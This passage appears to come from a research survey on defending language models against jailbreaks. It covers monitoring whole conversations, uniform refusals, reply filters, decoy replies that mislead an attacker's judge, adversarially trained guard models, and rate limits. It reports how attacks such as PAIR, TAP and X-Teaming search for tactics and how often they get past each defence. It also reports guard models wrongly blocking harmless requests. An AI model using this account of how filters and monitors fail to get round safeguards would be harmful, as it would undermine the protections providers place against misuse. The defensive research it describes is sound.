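3. When a group is large enough, a second classifier reads a sample of it and decides whether the messages together look like an attack.
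4. If they do, the system blocks every later message that falls into the group.

The second classifier is necessary because honest users often send similar requests too. Similarity alone would be a poor reason to block anyone.

Sabolić and colleagues tested two existing attacks with 35 harmful requests, letting the attacker see only whether the system blocked each message. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which was designed for this situation, got past the single-message classifier on 77% of requests but never got past the full system. The success rate of an adapted version of PAIR fell from 80% against the classifier to 9% against the full system. Success means the system let the harmful request through, and the study did not check whether a model would have answered it. Sabolić and colleagues also found that attackers who adapt to this kind of monitoring can defeat it, so providers shouldn't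 rely on it alone.

Monitoring a long conversation can take a lot of compute if the monitor rereads everything after each message. For 20 messages of equal length, it would read $1+2+\cdots+20=210$ messages' worth of text, compared with 20 for a monitor that reads each message once. Checking the whole history only after the tenth and twentieth messages would reduce the total from 210 to 30, but an attack could run for several messages before the next check.

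Using a cheaper model can also offset the cost of monitoring whole histories. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports that prices per token vary about tenfold between tiers of models, and cites evidence that monitors which read a sequence of messages still work well on cheap models.

### Refusals that reveal less

The simplest way to withhold information is to give the same refusal whatever the reason. The provider must also hold back the reply until its filters have finished, because a partial answer would show the attacker that a tactic was making progress.

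*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that does this. The target starts writing its reply while the filter examines the request, but the user sees nothing until the filter has decided. If the filter blocks the request, a refusal replaces whatever the target has written. Because the two run in parallel, the user waits only for the slower one. With Qwen2.5 72B, the filter reduced the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 29.3% to 10.0%, and of a set of attacks disguised as code from 15.2% to 0.1%. It wrongly blocked 2.2% of requests in one harmless set and 1.6% in another.

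Uniform refusals hinder some attackers much more than others. JSB could no longer distinguish a flat refusal from a harmless reinterpretation, and ASTRA would have less to analyse after a failure. A bandit algorithm that records only successes and failures would lose no information.

An attacker who learns only whether each message got through can still succeed if they can send enough messages. Both attacks in Sabolić and colleagues' study received only this feedback, and they usually beat the single-message classifier. The budget per request was 9,600 messages for PAIR and 250,000 for Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

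Uniform refusals are therefore more useful when combined with a limit on attempts. At a 5% success rate, one yes-or-no result carries about 0.29 bits of information. Five results carry at most 1.4 bits, which is less than the 1.6 bits needed to identify the best of three equally plausible tactics with certainty.

### Filtering the replies

A disguise can hide a request's purpose from a filter, but a useful reply usually has to contain the harmful content. Filters on replies may therefore catch attacks that filters on prompts miss. Tan and colleagues tested both kinds on Qwen2.5 7B, using Llama Guard (a guard model from Meta) and Jev, the model JSB uses as its judge. The table gives success rates in percent.

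| Attack | No filter | Llama Guard on prompts | Llama Guard on replies | Jev on replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSB | 86 | 47 | 28 | 1 |
| TAP | 76 | 33 | 23 | 4 |
| PAIR | 57 | 32 | 24 | 3 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 45 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

JSB's 1% is weaker evidence for the filter than the other attacks' results, because JSB and the filter both rely on Jev's scores. JSB stops when Jev scores a reply at 0.7 or more, and the filter blocks any reply that Jev scores at 0.5 or more, so the filter would block every reply that ended a JSB search. The other attacks used different judges.

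Tan and colleagues applied the filters only to the final prompt or reply from each attack, so the attacks searched without a filter in place. An attacker who met the filter during the search might learn to get around it, or might do worse, because a filter that blocks partial answers removes the graded feedback that guides JSB. The comparison also leaves out harmless requests, so it doesn't show how many good replies the Jev filter would block.

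Researchers often test defences only against fixed attacks, which don't adapt to the defence. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) presents a defence that rewrites prompts before the target sees them. It distinguishes between attackers who know about a defence and those who don't, but its experiments use fixed attacks and so cover only attackers who don't know. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences with attacks that adapted to them, so results from fixed attacks are probably too optimistic.

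### Replies that mislead the attacker's judge

TAP's results with a weaker judge showed that false successes can ruin a search by ending it too early. Some defences are designed to cause this.

Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, built a system called ProAct, which replaces refusals with decoys:

1. A monitor checks whether the target has refused a request for safety reasons.
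2. If it has, a second model writes a harmless reply that looks like a successful jailbreak. This model sees only a short summary of the request, which makes it less likely to write something harmful.
3. A third model, standing in for the attacker's judge, checks whether the decoy is convincing. If it isn't, the second model tries again.

The table gives success rates in percent on 100 HarmBench requests.

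| Target | TAP | TAP against ProAct | X-Teaming | X-Teaming against ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67 | 12 | 99 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78 | 0 | 100 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 0 | 77 | 13 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1 | 0 | 54 | 29 |

ProAct does nothing if the target complies straight away, which may explain why it helped Qwen least against X-Teaming. An additional filter can trigger decoys in those cases. On GPT-4.1 mini, a filter on the replies reduced X-Teaming's success rate to 14%, and adding ProAct reduced it to 1%. Zhao and colleagues argue that a decoy only has to fool the attacker once, unlike an ordinary filter, which has to catch every attack.

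It is not entirely clear how the paper measured success. It takes its success rates from the attack programs' own reports, but a program fooled by a decoy should also report a success. Some further check must have separated the decoys from the real successes.

Decoys could also make it harder for an attacker to learn which tactics work better. Suppose tactic A works 10% of the time, B works 60% of the time, and every failure is a refusal. If decoys fool the attacker's judge 91% of the time, about as often as ProAct's best version fooled its test judges, A appears to work 91.9% of the time and B 96.4%. The gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to 4.5. The attacker would then need over 200 tries of each tactic, instead of about five, for the expected gap to be twice its standard error.

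*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites every reply to sound more harmful to an automated judge without changing the reply's meaning. A separate model checks that the original and the rewritten version imply each other. The attacker may then stop at a harmless reply, or build the rest of the conversation on a message that achieved nothing.

Gong and colleagues found that D-Judge reduced the average success rate of five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o from 58.3% to 8.6%. The best guard model they tested reduced it only to 40.4%. They judged success on the original reply at the point where the attack ended, so the rewriting could not directly distort the results.

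The attacker can recover some of the loss. X-Teaming, the strongest attack against D-Judge, succeeded on 17.0% of requests in the main test and 30.8% when it kept going after its judge gave the maximum score. Warning X-Teaming's judge about rewritten replies made no difference. The choice of judge mattered more. In a separate test with a different scoring scale, X-Teaming succeeded on 6.4% of requests with GPT-4o as its judge and 34.8% with GPT-5.4. Without D-Judge, the figures were 51.6% and 65.2%.

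Gong and colleagues acknowledge that D-Judge is unlikely to stop prompts that an attacker has already perfected on other models. ProAct probably has the same weakness when such a prompt works on the first try, because the target model never refuses.

Other systems use decoys to learn about the attacker. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) adds a "bait model" that gives vague, unusable answers and asks follow-up questions to draw out the user's intentions. *HoneyTrap* (2026) uses several cooperating agents to make attackers believe they are close to succeeding.

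### The cost to honest users

Explaining a refusal helps legitimate users, but it could also help an attacker choose the next tactic. A nurse who asks about dangerous drug doses and gets an unexplained refusal can't tell whether to reword the question, give more context or look elsewhere. One compromise is to name the policy behind a refusal without identifying the words that triggered it. An attacker would still learn something, but much less than from a detailed explanation.

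Decoys are worse for anyone the system wrongly suspects. The nurse would get a confident answer with no real content, and might act on it. Zhao and colleagues report that ProAct does not affect the target's usefulness, but they measured this on IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. Its requests are mostly ordinary and unlikely to trigger ProAct, so the result is weak evidence about the effect on people with legitimate questions on sensitive subjects.

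People who get a fake answer to a harmless request may be fairly common. YuFeng-XGuard, one of the better guard models in Qi and colleagues' tests, passed only 59.0% of the harmless requests in JBB-Benign, a benchmark of requests that resemble harmful ones. If that guard triggered the decoys, the other 41% would get a fake answer.

D-Judge's rewriting affects ordinary users as well as attackers, but the answers should still be true. The average score fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which uses a language model to grade conversations. D-Judge is designed to change how such graders react, so the drop may overstate the harm. Scores hardly changed on IFEval, which doesn't depend on that kind of grading. Rewriting takes about 5.4 milliseconds per token, and replies in ordinary use are rewritten 1.5 times on average, so a 500-token reply would take about four seconds longer.

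### A target that keeps changing

After a provider retrains a model or its filters, an attacker's old records can be misleading in the same way as outdated results from a proxy model, and where the provider bans accounts, relying on those records also means losing more of them. For example, tactic A might have worked on 40 of 50 requests before retraining but work only 10% of the time afterwards. An attacker who keeps counting the old results would lose about 12 accounts under the five-refusal rule before A's estimated success rate fell to 40%.

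Retraining on a fixed collection of attacks has limits. Yin and colleagues point out that guard models trained on known attacks may fall behind new ones, and that broadening their coverage can make them refuse more harmless requests. Qi and colleagues try to address both problems with DARWIN-Guard, a guard model that trains against the DARWIN attack as the attack itself improves. Each round works like this:

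1. DARWIN disguises harmful and harmless requests, looking for versions that the current guard misclassifies.
2. The guard trains on the disguised requests and the originals, with the correct labels.
3. DARWIN adds new tactics and updates its choices using feedback from the guard, and the next round begins.

If $x$ is a request, $\tilde x$ its disguised version and $y$ the correct label, the guard $G$ learns to minimise

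$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(G(\tilde x),y)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(G(x),y)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong answers. The second term keeps the guard accurate on ordinary requests.

Qi and colleagues measured unsafe recall, the share of harmful prompts that a guard flags, and averaged it over nine benchmarks. They gave each version of the training the same budget and number of examples.

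| Training method | Average unsafe recall (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed set of attacks from the final 200 tactics | 89.6 |
| New attacks each round, from a fixed pool of 100 tactics | 90.3 |
| New attacks each round, from a fixed pool of 200 tactics | 92.5 |
| Growing pool, without feedback from the guard | 91.7 |
| Full DARWIN-Guard | 95.0 |

Full training cut the share of harmful prompts that the guard missed from 10.4% to 5.0%. About half of that reduction came from generating new attacks against the current guard, and the rest from letting the attacker's tactics develop alongside the guard.

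The guard also improved against families of attack that Qi and colleagues had left out of the training. The success rate of these attacks fell from 54% to 26% as the pool grew from 50 tactics to 200, but only to 49% when the pool stayed at 50. This suggests that the guard learned something more general than a list of known tactics.

Attackers also improve between rounds. DARWIN's attack with 150 tactics succeeded 84% of the time against the guard from the 50-tactic stage. A provider that stopped retraining could therefore lose much of its protection.

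Even a guard with 95% recall isn't enough without limits on attempts. If it misses 5% of harmful messages at random and the target answers whatever gets through, the attacker has a 22.6% chance of success in five tries, as in the earlier example.

DARWIN-Guard passed 80.0% of the harmless requests in JBB-Benign, the most of any guard tested, and 97.6% of those in XSTest, another test of excessive refusals. When it was trained without harmless requests, it passed only 25.0% of JBB-Benign. When the training included harmless requests but didn't disguise them, it passed 59.0%, presumably because it had learned to treat disguises themselves as a sign of harm.

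A guard that blocks one in five borderline requests could still cause serious trouble for people who often send them. Someone who sends only requests like those in JBB-Benign would reach five refusals after 25 messages on average. Guards that wrongly block fewer requests therefore make it easier to enforce strict bans fairly.

Some defences adapt much faster than a provider can retrain a guard. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which one model checks each reply and blocks harmful ones. When it blocks a reply, another model writes a new rule for screening future prompts. Writing a rule takes about two seconds, and checking prompts against the rules adds 11 to 15 milliseconds.

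An attacker who finds a tactic that this system catches would have very little time to refine it before the rules changed. But the system writes a rule only after it detects a harmful reply, so attacks it misses produce no new rules. Rules also accumulate quickly, and a test of 520 prompts produced roughly 240. A rule based on one attack's wording could easily block harmless requests too.

### What providers do now

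Several developers now run classifiers to block requests for dangerous biological information and some kinds of help with cyberattacks. According to Sabolić and colleagues, today's classifiers mostly judge each message separately.

Providers also limit attempts in other ways. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) studies how companies stop others from using a model's answers to copy it. Citing 2026 documents from Anthropic and Google, it lists usage quotas, rate limits, analysis of user behaviour, monitoring for coordinated activity and enforcement of the terms of service. The same measures make it harder to learn which jailbreaks work.

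Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of misuse depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them. In a passage of the November essay quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he says that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it can improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found were not yet good enough for more capable models.

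Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models lose less of their ability when jailbroken. If this holds, it makes sense to set a higher standard for those models. Delaying general release also keeps most attackers from practising on the new model while Anthropic improves its filters, though they can still practise on older models and hope the same tactics work on the new one.
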